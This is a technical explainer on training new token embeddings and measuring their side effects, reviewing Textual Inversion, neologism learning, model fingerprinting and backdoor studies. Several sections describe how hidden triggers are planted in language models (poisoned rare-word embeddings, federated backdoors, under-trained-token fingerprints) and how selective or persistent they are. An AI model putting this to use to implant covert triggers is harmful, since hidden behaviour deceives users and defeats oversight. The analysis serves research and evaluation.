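The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators, in which a transformer called a text encoder processes the prompt. A method called Textual Inversion adds a new word to such a system, such as a name for one particular dog, by training only the word's input row on a few photographs. The system then often draws the dog but leaves out the rest of the prompt, such as a Santa hat. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the length of the new vector, which was often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words.

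Their training settings make such growth easy. With a learning rate of 0.005, one full Adam step moves a row of 768 numbers by 0.005 × √768, or about 0.14, which is a third of an ordinary row's length. Training lasted up to 500 steps.

Kim and colleagues describe two problems with long vectors. One is that the token's position in the prompt has less effect. CLIP's text encoder adds a position vector p to each input row, then normalises the sum. For a row with length m and direction v, the sum is mv + p. Normalisation ignores overall length, so the result is the same as for v + p/m, and the position's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/m. If p has length 0.2 and is at right angles to v, adding it turns the vector by 27 degrees when m = 0.4, but by only 0.6 degrees when m = 20.

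The other problem arises in the layers themselves. Each step in a pre-norm transformer computes an update from the normalised vector and adds it to the original:

x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

The normalised input always has about the same length, so the update F can't exceed a maximum length B, however long x is. When x is longer than B, the update can turn it by at most arcsin(B/‖x‖). With B = 0.2, the limit is 30 degrees for a vector of length 0.4 but only 0.6 degrees for one of length 20. This makes it difficult for later layers to add information from the rest of the prompt to a very long vector.

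To test the effect on position, Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a token's position from the encoder's first normalised vectors. It was 100% accurate for ordinary tokens, but its accuracy fell rapidly as they lengthened a token's row beyond the normal range, and it was close to zero for words learned by Textual Inversion. They also found that each layer turned the new word's vector by an average of 21.3 degrees with Textual Inversion and 33.5 degrees when the vector was kept at normal length. The smaller turn with Textual Inversion fits the prediction, but 21 degrees per layer is still considerable, so their description of the layers as nearly inactive is too strong.

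Their remedy, Directional Textual Inversion, holds the vector's length at the vocabulary's average and trains only its direction. At each update, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the vector, takes a step of fixed size, and rescales the result to the chosen length. It also pulls the direction slightly towards that of a related ordinary word, such as "dog".

In Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that uses CLIP encoders, this method raised the score for matching the prompt from 0.292 to 0.522, but similarity to the photographed subject fell from 0.561 to 0.450. Without the pull towards an ordinary word, the prompt score was 0.436 and the subject score was 0.507, so fixing the length and changing the optimizer produced more than half of the gain in prompt matching. In a survey with 96 valid responses, participants chose the new method's images as the best match for the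 prompt 67% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary Textual Inversion and 22% for a third method.

The vector has to be the right length during training. Shortening it afterwards improved the match with the prompt but made the subject less recognisable. Fixing the length at 5 during training lowered both scores compared with fixing it at the average, and fixing it at the shortest length in the vocabulary reduced them to 0.074 and 0.030. The result at the shortest length fits the same formula, because a token vector much shorter than the position vector contributes little to their sum.

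### What carries over to language models

The position problem mostly doesn't apply to current language models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside attention by an angle that depends on the token's position. This happens after normalisation, so an input row with a large norm can't obscure the position. GPT-2 and some other older models do have the problem because, like CLIP, they add a position vector to the input row.

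The limit on turning depends only on the pre-norm design, which these language models share. Kim and colleagues also tested SANA 1.5, an image generator that uses a Gemma language model as its text encoder. Their method raised its prompt-matching score from 0.621 to 0.744 and barely changed similarity to the subject. Since Gemma uses rotary embeddings, restored position information can't explain the gain. Easier turning could explain it, but the pull towards an ordinary word and the different optimizer may also have contributed.

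A language model also uses the trigger's vector differently from an image generator, which uses the encoder's final vector at every position, including the new word's own. A language model predicts the answer from later positions, which access the trigger only through attention. Because attention uses normalised vectors, a long trigger vector doesn't automatically get more weight, but it changes less from layer to layer and takes in less of the text before it.

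This may be harmless for a trigger that should work the same way everywhere, but it could matter when the trigger's meaning depends on the preceding words, as in "not flattering". The hinge-loss results only partly fit this prediction. Limiting the vector's length raised the score for negated requests from 76% to 89% with two words, but only from 89% to 91% with one word.

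## How are side effects measured, and what has single-row training shown?

To look for side effects, a developer runs the model on clean inputs before and after training and compares the results. The developer can compare the model's probabilities, answers or weights, and one of these can look unchanged even when a serious problem shows up in another.

### Comparing probabilities

The strictest test compares every logit of the original and modified models on the same clean prompts. If only the input row of an untied model has changed, all the logits should match exactly, so a mismatch usually means that the software failed to freeze other weights. Rounding can also cause tiny differences when the two runs use different batch sizes or matrix sizes, and running the original model under both conditions shows how large these are. The test doesn't show whether a difference matters. In a tied model,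 the trigger's logit will almost certainly change, and the developer needs to measure how much probability this takes from other tokens.

KL divergence, which Hewitt used to measure the damage to GPT-2, shows this. At one position in a text it is

KL = Σ_i p_i·log(p_i / p'_i)

where p_i and p'_i are again token i's probabilities before and after training. Developers usually average it over many positions, which can hide a concentrated change: an average of 0.001 nats could be a tiny shift everywhere or a shift of 1 nat at one position in a thousand. The formula also weights each token by its old probability, so it is not very sensitive to an unused token that has become likely. If the trigger rises from one in a billion to 1% and all other tokens shrink equally, the divergence is only 0.010 nats. Swapping p and p' gives 0.151 nats for the same change.

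Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to each actual next token, so gains and losses can cancel. If that probability rises from 20% to 40% at one position and falls from 40% to 20% at another, perplexity stays the same even though both predictions changed a lot.

The table shows how little these averages change when the trigger's own probability rises. This assumes that only the trigger's output row has changed and that the trigger's probability has risen from practically zero to the same value at every step.

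| Trigger's probability per token | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in perplexity | 500-token answers containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

At one in 10,000, a perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.001, which nobody would notice in a report.

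### Comparing answers

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Some benchmarks can't detect a change to the trigger's output row. Many multiple-choice tests count whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's answer. Changing the trigger's output row multiplies all four probabilities by the same factor, so the score stays the same even if the trigger has taken most of the probability.

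Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. After training, it gets 40 of those 900 wrong but answers 40 of the other 100 correctly. Its accuracy is still 90%, although 80 answers (8%) have changed. The model has become worse for users who ask the 40 questions it used to get right.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, called such changes instance-wise side effects and proposed a consistency score to measure them. Let s_i be the score of the original model's answer to example i, s'_i the score after training, and s̄ and s̄' the two averages. The consistency score is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

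C = Σ_i (s_i − s̄)(s'_i − s̄') / √(Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² · Σ_i (s'_i − s̄')²)

C is 1 if the scores haven't changed. In the example with 1,000 questions, both models answer the same 860 correctly. Scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 gives C = (0.86 − 0.9²) / (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.56.

This number is a correlation, not the share of answers that stayed the same, which was 92%. If every answer became worse by the same amount, C would still be 1. Right-or-wrong scoring also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting changed answers avoids these problems, but for free-form text someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

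### Counting stray triggers and stray behaviour

The most direct test for a generative model is to have it answer clean prompts and count how often it writes the trigger. The count should use token IDs, because software often omits control tokens from the text it displays. The sample should also be large, because even if none of 1,000 answers contains the trigger, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Recording the trigger's probability at every position is more sensitive, since the sum of these probabilities estimates how many triggers the model would generate, even if none appeared.

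Developers also need to measure how often the trained behaviour appears without the trigger. They have to subtract the rate in the original model, which would also reply to some prompts in code, for example, if that were the trained behaviour. Inputs that resemble the trigger need a separate test. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a dialogue system learns to reply "happy new year" to the same greeting and might then also say it to a user who writes "I am happy".

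Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used both kinds of test on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a new token's input and output rows while keeping the rest of the model frozen. To make the model associate harmful advice with the token, they then fine-tuned it on such advice with the token as the system prompt, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They measured how harmful the model's advice was under ordinary system prompts that didn't ask for harm. They also tested 21 typed prompts, including English descriptions of the behaviour and imitations of the token's name. For advice on extreme sports and finance, none of these typed prompts raised the danger score by more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

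In a comparison model, the new token's row was left as a copy of the row for "thing", and only the LoRA training was done. Given typed English descriptions of the token, this model gave misaligned answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the model with the trained token. But a typed imitation of the token brought the harmful advice back. A test using only the descriptions would have missed this, and any test can miss similar inputs that it doesn't include. These results depend on the LoRA training, so they don't show what training a single row does by itself.

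### Comparing weights

The easiest measure is how far every other row has moved, since it needs no prompts. For each row, the developer subtracts the old vector from the new one and takes the length of the difference. If only the trigger's row was trained, every other distance must be exactly zero. This check catches weight decay on rows that were supposed to stay frozen. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay strength of 0.01, weight decay shrinks every row by 0.2% over 1,000 steps. The same check can cover the model's other weights.

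However, the distance that rows move is a poor guide to the size of a side effect. Adding the same vector to every output row changes no probabilities, however long the vector is. In a tied model, changing only the trigger's row can make the trigger likely on clean prompts, even though no other row moves.

### One altered vector in a text classifier

Early experiments on single rows come from research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once, and first trained it to classify texts. They then chose a rare letter pair such as "cf" or "mb" as the trigger and trained only its input row, rescaling the row to its original length after each step. For comparison, they trained all the weights on data containing the trigger. The table gives accuracy on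 clean test sets.

| Task | Test examples | Original model | Only the trigger's row changed | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, two classes | 1,000 | 92.55% | 92.55% | 91.51% |
| Film sentences, five classes | 2,000 | 54.59% | 54.59% | 53.57% |
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | 93.58% | 93.57% | 88.56% |
| Amazon product reviews | 400,000 | 97.03% | 97.00% | 96.42% |
| Matching answers to questions | 6,000 | 91.56% | 91.56% | 90.08% |
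| Finding duplicate questions | 40,000 | 91.41% | 91.38% | 89.96% |

Accuracy stayed the same on half the tasks and fell by at most 0.03 percentage points on the others. The drops correspond to roughly 3 of the IMDb reviews, 120 of the Amazon reviews and 12 of the question pairs. They probably occurred because a few of these texts contained the trigger, as a review of a memory card might contain "mb". Yang and colleagues describe the trigger as a word that doesn't appear in the clean test set, but in that case no answer could have changed. In each of the three tasks, the accuracy after the change was also the same to two decimal places whichever data had trained the row, as one would expect if the same few texts set off the trigger every time.

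In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) trained the embedding rows of rare words while the rest of the model was also learning. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their changes. Yoo and Kwak simulated 100 participants, 10 per round. At fixed intervals, one participant first trained its whole copy on the ordinary task, then trained only the rows of words such as "cf" on examples containing the trigger. The model, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, was trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic and film sentences by sentiment.

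In all five settings, accuracy on clean texts was virtually the same as in runs without a trigger. The ordinary task hardly ever used the rare words' rows, so training on it and training the trigger didn't interfere with each other. Training the entire embedding matrix on the trigger examples instead significantly reduced accuracy on the newsgroup posts.

### Why these clean scores were bound to look good

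Both studies trained only the trigger's input row, which a model looks up only when the word occurs. Yang and colleagues include a penalty for changed answers on clean texts in their training goal, but they point out that this penalty is always zero if the trigger never occurs in those texts. Yoo and Kwak likewise choose words that are absent from the clean data. The clean score therefore confirms that the software changed only the intended row, but it would have been almost the same whatever values that row had taken.

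A small test set makes this even easier. If a word occurs in one text out of 10,000, a test set of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of not containing it, but a service that receives a million prompts a day would get about 100 prompts containing it.

The classifiers also lack an output layer over the vocabulary, where a generative model's side effects on clean inputs could arise. Their softmax covers only a small set of labels (20 for the newsgroup posts), so the trigger has no output row or logit. It therefore can't take probability from other words, and the classifier can't output it. A classifier also gives its answer in one step, so a small change can't grow over a long text. These experiments are good evidence that changing an input row doesn't affect results on inputs without the trigger, which the arithmetic already guarantees, but they provide no evidence about a tied generative model's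 clean outputs.

Yoo and Kwak ran one generative test, in which they trained BART to write news headlines. BART has tied embeddings, so changing the trigger's row could have made the model more likely to produce the trigger in ordinary headlines. When they discuss this test, they focus on headlines for texts that contain the trigger and don't report how many other headlines included it.

### Changing few weights or many

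Zhang and colleagues asked whether side effects on individual answers depend on how many weights training changes. They taught BERT classifiers to respond to "cf", either by training all 110 million weights or by limiting the changes. In their best method, training starts with every weight free to change and repeatedly restores the original values of those that have changed least, until only 1,000 weights remain changed.

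The table shows the results for film sentences with two classes, where the original accuracy was 92.03%. The last column is an estimate based on the accuracy and consistency figures that treats each answer as either right or wrong.

| Weights changed | How the weights were limited | Accuracy | Consistency | Answers changed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | No limit | 90.14% | 0.511 | 8.0% |
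| 22 million | Penalty on the size of changes | 92.09% | 0.984 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | Random choice | 91.97% | 0.818 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | Choice before the limited training | 90.94% | 0.824 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | Choice during training | 92.09% | 0.920 | 1.2% |

Training all the weights lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but changed about 8% of the answers. With 1,000 weights chosen during training, accuracy nearly matched the original model's, and only about 1% of the answers changed. On IMDb reviews, consistency likewise rose from 0.697 to 0.941.

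The number of changed weights can't be the whole explanation. The model with the highest consistency had 22 million changed weights, although it also learned the trigger less reliably. Two methods that each changed 1,000 weights got different results. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only 100,000 randomly chosen weights to change, accuracy fell to 84.40% and consistency to 0.434. To support their view, they prove that limiting the number of changed weights limits the complexity of what a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, can learn. But that limit doesn't determine how a large model's answers to ordinary texts will change.

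Which weights change seems to matter more. More than half of the 1,000 weights that the best method selected were in the input row for "cf". Nothing in the method favoured that row in advance, so its weights were selected because changing them was most useful. The remaining weights were elsewhere in the model, where changing them could affect clean texts. If all the changes had been in the "cf" row, no answers would have changed on texts without "cf".

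Zhang and colleagues also tested dialogue models with 22 million weights. In one test, they taught the model a fixed reply to "May the force be with you" and scored its other replies with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference answer. The average score fell only from 0.165 to 0.160 when they trained all the weights, and to 0.161 when they changed 5 million. The consistency of the individual scores was 0.157 and 0.330, respectively, so the replies changed much more than the averages suggest. These consistency figures probably exaggerate the harm, because an equally good reply in different words can have a very different BLEU score. The trigger was a phrase of ordinary words, so the model had no rare token's row to store it in.

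### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

No known study from 2025 or 2026 trains a single row of a generative model and reports either the KL divergence on clean prompts or how often the model writes the new token unasked. Some experiments prevent unasked generation by design. Hewitt and colleagues barred their Gemma models from producing the new words, and Africa and Holmes deleted the new token's rows before anyone used the model.

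Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, added two new words to Mistral 7B Instruct and let the model generate them. One word was for answers under 50 words and the other for answers suited to children. For each word, they trained one input embedding row of 4,096 numbers. Mistral 7B has untied embeddings, so this training could not change the outputs on clean prompts, although adding each word's untrained output row could.

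Their quality test doesn't check this, because the answers they rated for the new words all came from prompts that contained those words. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, rated the accuracy and relevance of answers from 1 to 10. The median was 9 with and without the new words, while the mean was highest for the original model and lowest when the prompt contained both words. They also noticed the trained model sometimes invented words such as "Poornessily" when asked to describe the word for child-friendly answers. They suspect it was trying to produce the new word, which had never appeared in an answer during training. They don't say how often it invented words.

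*Token Distillation* (2025) gives the clearest report of models generating a new token unprompted. The paper describes a way to add whole words to a vocabulary by training only the new rows, so that the model handles each new token as it handled the same word split into several tokens. The only models tested with tied input and output embeddings were two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. For these models, the training objective did not limit the length of the new rows, and the models ended up always generating one particular new token whose row had become very long.

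We would expect this from a long row in a tied model, because each logit is the dot product of the final hidden state and a token's row. Suppose the final hidden state has length 100 and the best ordinary token has a row of length 1 at a cosine of 0.3, which gives a logit of 30. A new row of length 20 needs a cosine of only 0.05 to reach a logit of 100, and the softmax then gives it nearly all the probability. The case involved many new tokens and a different training goal from a trigger's, so we can't tell from it how often a trained trigger would cause the same failure. But it shows that training new rows can ruin a tied model's output even when every original weight stays frozen.

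Training on ordinary text could make this failure less likely, because it lets the loss push a new token's logit down in many different contexts, which a training set of only triggered prompts can't do. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes training only the new rows of a tied matrix on 600 billion tokens of multilingual text. This wasn't enough to integrate the new vocabulary, and the developers went on to train the whole model.

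## What changes when other weights are trained along with the trigger?

Training just the trigger's embedding row can only elicit behavior the frozen model is already capable of, so developers often train an adapter, the whole embedding table or the entire model along with the trigger. Prompts without the trigger then pass through changed weights, so their outputs can change too.

### Why the guarantees end

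Each layer multiplies the vector x at a position by learned matrices. When the model trains on a prompt that contains the trigger, plain gradient descent changes such a matrix W by

ΔW = −η·g·xᵀ

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product Wx. On a clean prompt, the same matrix receives a different vector x', and the product changes by

ΔW·x' = −η·g·(x·x')

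The clean prompt's result therefore moves along the same line as the training prompt's, in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs. If x and x' have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the clean prompt's result moves 90% as far as the training prompt's. Hidden states share a large average component, so this dot product is rarely close to zero.

Looking up an input row follows the same formula, because it is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. The vectors for two different tokens have a dot product of zero, so the trigger's examples can't change another token's input row unless they also contain that token. The matrices inside the layers never receive inputs of this kind, so the same guarantee doesn't apply to them.

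LoRA doesn't restore the guarantee, because the small matrices it adds to W also act on every position of every prompt.

The loss can correct unwanted changes on clean prompts only if the training data include clean prompts. If every example contains the trigger, a model that shows the new behaviour everywhere has the same loss as one that shows it only after the trigger. Training then produces whichever model is easier to reach from the starting weights.

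### A reserved token that broke addition

Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues measured how far a trained behaviour can spread in *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026). They used a reserved token of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as a new multiplication sign and trained the model on 1,000 problems such as 20 [token] 26 = 520. The training data contained no addition. In one copy, they trained only the token's vector of 3,072 numbers, and in another, they trained all of the model's roughly 3 billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that matched the sum or product on 1,000 test examples.

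| Prompt | Answer counted | Original model | All weights trained | Only the token's vector trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [token] b | product | 4.8% | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| a * b | product | 63.5% | 77.0% | 63.7% |
| a + b | sum | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| a + b | product | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |

After full training, the model multiplied numbers joined by a plus sign almost as often as numbers joined by the trigger. It had learned to multiply any two numbers in this format, so the trigger made little difference. Testing only prompts with the trigger would have made the training look successful.

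This model has tied embeddings, so training the trigger's vector could have changed clean outputs through the token's own logit. The addition results show no sign of that. Accuracy on ordinary multiplication rose from 63.5% to 63.7%, or two answers in 1,000. Making the model more likely to output the trigger could hardly have produced more correct products, so sampling or rounding is a better explanation.

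In another experiment, Pethkar and colleagues taught seven models 100 invented words using 1,000 sentences, then measured how much the loss on Wikipedia text rose. They also tried prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few vectors placed in front of the text. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original loss | All weights | LoRA | Prompt tuning | New rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
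| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2.43 | +9.10 | +8.80 | +0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.62 | +0.51 | +1.35 | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.42 | +1.24 | +8.36 | +0.69 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.73 | +11.59 | +1.60 | +2.19 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.43 | +7.37 | +8.60 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

LoRA did more damage than full training in four of the seven models, so training only a small number of weights does not prevent damage. But the sizes of these losses are a poor guide to the effects of competent fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 1.5B ended with a loss of 14.32, which is worse than the roughly 11.9 it would have scored by giving each of its about 150,000 tokens the same probability. Any developer would have noticed this and chosen gentler settings.

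A third experiment added tokens for other languages to Qwen2.5 3B. When only the new rows were trainable, the loss on English text fell by 0.04 with Spanish and 0.08 with German. Pethkar and colleagues suggest that learning a related language may have helped the model's English. But this can't happen on text made only of old tokens, because under softmax the new rows can only take probability away from those tokens. The English test passages probably contained some of the new tokens, or the two measurements differed in some other way.

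### Fingerprints trained into whole models

Much of the older evidence comes from fingerprinting, where a developer teaches a model a secret reply to a secret prompt and can later use it to prove that someone else's model is a copy. The fingerprint must not disturb ordinary use and must survive further fine-tuning, so researchers measured its effect on ordinary use and whether it survived.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fingerprinted eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. They made ten secret prompts from jumbles of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary tokens, and trained the models to answer each one with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". To keep the models from producing nonsense, they added five ordinary instruction examples for each secret one, for a total of 60.

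One study compared training all the weights, training only the embedding table, and training the table together with an adapter that adds e·A·B to each input row e. In the study's plots, training all the weights severely lowered zero-shot scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Training only the embedding table lowered them even more, while training it with the adapter hardly changed them.

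Xu and colleagues let the whole embedding table change, so their result for embedding-only training doesn't contradict the guarantee for a single row. They hadn't picked rare tokens for the secret prompts, and many of the tokens also occur in ordinary text. Training on the 50 ordinary examples also changed the rows of common words. Because every other weight was frozen, the model could learn the fingerprint only through changes to the embedding rows.

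The adapter version's good clean scores are for the released model, which lacks an essential part of the trigger. The publisher keeps the adapter private, and without it the model doesn't respond to the secret prompts at all.

Each fingerprinted model then went through ordinary fine-tuning on up to five other datasets. Every fingerprint survived when the adapter was put back. In the ten models that only continue text, the success rate was 32–44% for fingerprints trained into all the weights and 40–48% for those trained into the embedding table.

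Part of the early damage came from computing the loss on the secret prompts as well as the replies, which trained the models to write random strings. Xu and colleagues then computed the loss only on the replies and placed the random strings in a natural dialogue, which lowered the starting loss from above 3 to about 1. When they trained all weights this way, 11 of 12 models still gave the secret reply every time after later fine-tuning, and the other did so 75% of the time. The average score on 24 benchmarks rose slightly, perhaps because of the ordinary instruction examples.

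Ordinary instructions never set off these fingerprints, but jumbled text similar to the trigger sometimes did. In Llama 2 13B, such text set off the fingerprint 0% of the time after fine-tuning on one instruction dataset, 0.9% after a second and 35.7% after a third, Dolly. All three versions started from the same fingerprinted model, so later training that doesn't include a trigger can still make it less selective. Xu and colleagues also generated 2,000 texts from each of four models, using only the start-of-text marker as the prompt. The secret reply appeared in one text from Llama 2 7B and in none from the other three models.

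### Fingerprints made of under-trained tokens

In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) built their fingerprints from tokens that Land and Bartolo's method flags as under-trained. The secret prompt was a string of 11 to 15 such tokens, and the reply was a string of five. They trained all the weights of four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on this pair alone for 30 epochs (passes through the data).

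To test for accidental triggering, they gave each model 500 strings of random tokens in the same form as its secret prompt. They repeated the test with fingerprints made from other material. The table shows how often the random strings produced the secret reply.

| Material of the fingerprint | Llama 2 7B Chat | Vicuna 7B | AmberChat | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
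| Under-trained tokens inside a dialogue | 23.8% | not learned | 44.4% | 17.0% |
| Random tokens from the whole vocabulary | 92.6% | not learned | 40.0% | not learned |
| Jumbles in the style of Xu and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 40.4% | 100% |

When the trigger used random ordinary tokens, Llama 2 mostly learned to give the secret reply to any meaningless string. Under-trained tokens made the fingerprint much more selective, probably because their vectors differ from those of ordinary tokens and are easy for the model to recognise.

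If so, a different string of under-trained tokens might also set it off, and this test can't show whether it does. The random strings came from the whole vocabulary, and only about 2% of it counted as under-trained, so a 15-token string contained 0.3 under-trained tokens on average. The test also doesn't cover ordinary prompts.

For those, Cai and colleagues measured accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and SciQ, a set of science questions. They report minimal changes, which they show in a chart. The addition experiment shows why two accuracy scores are weak evidence after full training with no clean examples, because the model could have lost an ability that neither benchmark tests.

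The fingerprint in Llama 2 survived fine-tuning on four other datasets, the largest with 200,000 examples. Cai and colleagues say it also survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but they don't mention Gemma, the only one of their four models with tied embeddings. They attribute the survival to the rarity of the tokens, since later data seldom update their embedding rows. Rarity wasn't enough to preserve the trigger in a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who trained all the weights of eleven models on the rare word "cf". After later fine-tuning, the trigger worked 0% of the time in ten of them. Those models had also learned it poorly before that fine-tuning, so the two results don't directly conflict.

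### Phrases that fire by accident

A different risk with triggers made of ordinary words is that they can fire when the phrase appears in other text. *From Construction to Injection* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested fingerprints made of natural English phrases, installed in three models by knowledge editing, which computes a targeted change to some of the weights instead of running ordinary fine-tuning. When the phrase came at the end of another sentence, the models gave the secret reply 59–68% of the time, depending on the editing method. In lowercase, which changes the tokens, the rate was still 5–6%. At the beginning of a sentence, the rate was at most 9%.

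Fingerprints that mixed several languages never fired in this test. However, the test sentences were based on the English phrases, so they contained the wording of the English fingerprints but at most a translation of the mixed ones. The result shows that a translation doesn't set off the mixed fingerprint, but the test didn't cover similar mixtures of languages.

The editing itself did little harm to ordinary answers, lowering average question-answering accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points. LoRA, by contrast, overfitted the small fingerprint dataset and clearly damaged the models.

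A model can also respond to part of a phrase. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) trained an 80-million-parameter model to judge film reviews, with the phrase "tell me seriously" added to some of the positive ones. It then counted how many negative reviews the model called positive when they ended with the phrase or only its last word. The last column gives results for a model trained without the phrase.

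| Reviews | Full phrase | Only "seriously" | Model without trigger training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 99.2% | 20.9% | 9.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 72.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 85.0% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 77.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |

A single word of the phrase had a much weaker effect than the whole phrase, but it still produced two to four times as many errors as in the model without trigger training. Keeping more of the words strengthened the effect. The model was tiny, though Raghuram and colleagues saw similar trends in one with 780 million parameters. In a chatbot, "seriously" is common enough that even a weak response to it would often change the output.

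When the trigger is a single token, a shorter piece of its text can't activate its embedding row. If someone types an imitation of the token's name, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens. These can still cause the behaviour if other weights have learned it, as Africa and Holmes found in the comparison model that had no trained row.

A one-token trigger can still depend on its position. Raghuram and colleagues also measured the effect of position. A phrase that the model had always seen at the end of a film sentence worked 99.2% of the time there, 67.9% at the start and 35.2% at a random place. When other weights are trainable, they can learn the trigger together with its usual surroundings.

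### The ordinary word next to the trigger

In image generators, a behaviour can spread from a rare token to a common word beside it. DreamBooth, a method Google researchers introduced in 2022, fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of one subject. If the subject is a particular dog, each photograph has a caption like "a [identifier] dog", where the identifier is a rare token with little prior meaning. DreamBooth trains the generator's weights, whereas Textual Inversion trains only the new word's vector.

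Every caption contains the word "dog" as well as the identifier, so the model can lower its loss by making all dogs look like the one in the photographs. As a result, prompts for an ordinary dog tended to produce the user's dog. The DreamBooth paper calls this language drift, a term from research on language models that forget the usual meaning of words during fine-tuning.

The remedy, the prior-preservation loss, brings the clean prompt into the training data. Before training, the original model generates a set of images for "a dog". Training then minimises

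L = L_subject + λ·L_class

where L_subject is the loss on the photographs with the identifier, L_class is the loss on the generated images with the plain caption, and λ sets their relative weight. A change that makes every dog look the same now raises the second term. No one has to collect extra photographs, because the original model provides its own reference.

Training on the reference images protects the prompts that those images cover. It protects words such as "puppy" or "wolf" only to the extent that the model processes them like "dog". The same limit would apply to a language model whose clean examples all came from one kind of conversation.

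### Output rows that drift because their tokens are absent

Training the output head can damage tokens unrelated to the trigger. If a token is never the correct answer in the fine-tuning data, its output row gets only the softmax push described earlier. MiniMax gives the most detailed account of the consequences, from an investigation that began with the singer's name its M2 model couldn't write.

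MiniMax gave its pretrained model and the finished version the same example questions about pop groups. The pretrained model completed the answer with a singer's correct name, but the finished model did not, though it could still give his group and debut date. Fewer than five examples in the training data used after pretraining contained the token for his given name, Jiaqi.

MiniMax then compared the vectors before and after fine-tuning on conversations. The input rows had hardly changed, but the output row for "Jiaqi" had changed more than nearly any other. Before fine-tuning, its nearest neighbors among the output rows were mostly other Chinese names. Afterwards, they also included tool-call markers and meaningless fragments. This explains why the model could read the name but not write it.

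Many other tokens had drifted too. More than 40% of those with the largest changes were Japanese expressions that are common on blogs and commercial websites but were rare in the conversation data. The others included typesetting commands, Wikipedia template codes and Chinese spam phrases. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, the model wrote the word for "advantage" three times. It also replaced one Japanese word for "properly" with a near-synonym.

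A fairly small turn can cause such a swap. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 30 and a near-synonym has 29. If the correct token's output row turns by about 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95 with the old row) in a direction unrelated to the hidden state, its logit falls to about 28.5, making the near-synonym more likely.

For the repair, MiniMax divided the vocabulary of 200,064 tokens into random lists of about 8,000, shuffled each list and asked the model to repeat it. Across about 500 such conversations, every token appeared in the correct answer at least 20 times. The table compares the results with MiniMax's baseline. The cosines compare each token's output row before and after fine-tuning, and the table's last three rows come from 100 answers per prompt.

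| Measure | Baseline | With repetition data |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.9837 | 0.9992 |
| Lowest cosine | 0.3290 | 0.9711 |
| Tokens below 0.95 | 9,805 (4.9%) | 0 |
| Japanese tokens below 0.95 | 2,607 (29.7%) | 0 |
| Russian characters in answers about New Year's money | 47% | 1% |
| Russian characters in answers about a shrine on Mount Fuji | 5% | 1% |
| Chinese characters in Korean stories | 49% | 38% |

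With the repetition data, the model also passed 13 of 16 individual tests of rare words, while the baseline passed 4. The drop from 47% to 1% is far too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 5% to 1% could be.

These are the developer's own results, and no outside group has the training data needed to repeat the experiment. The Korean figures are also inconsistent. The table in MiniMax's account gives a baseline of 49%, but the text below it compares the same 38% with a "control baseline" of 30%. Compared with the 30% baseline, the repair made the mixing slightly worse. MiniMax may have used two comparison models, perhaps an earlier release and a control trained the same way. In that case, it's unclear which of them produced the 47% for Japanese, and part of the improvement could come from other differences in training.

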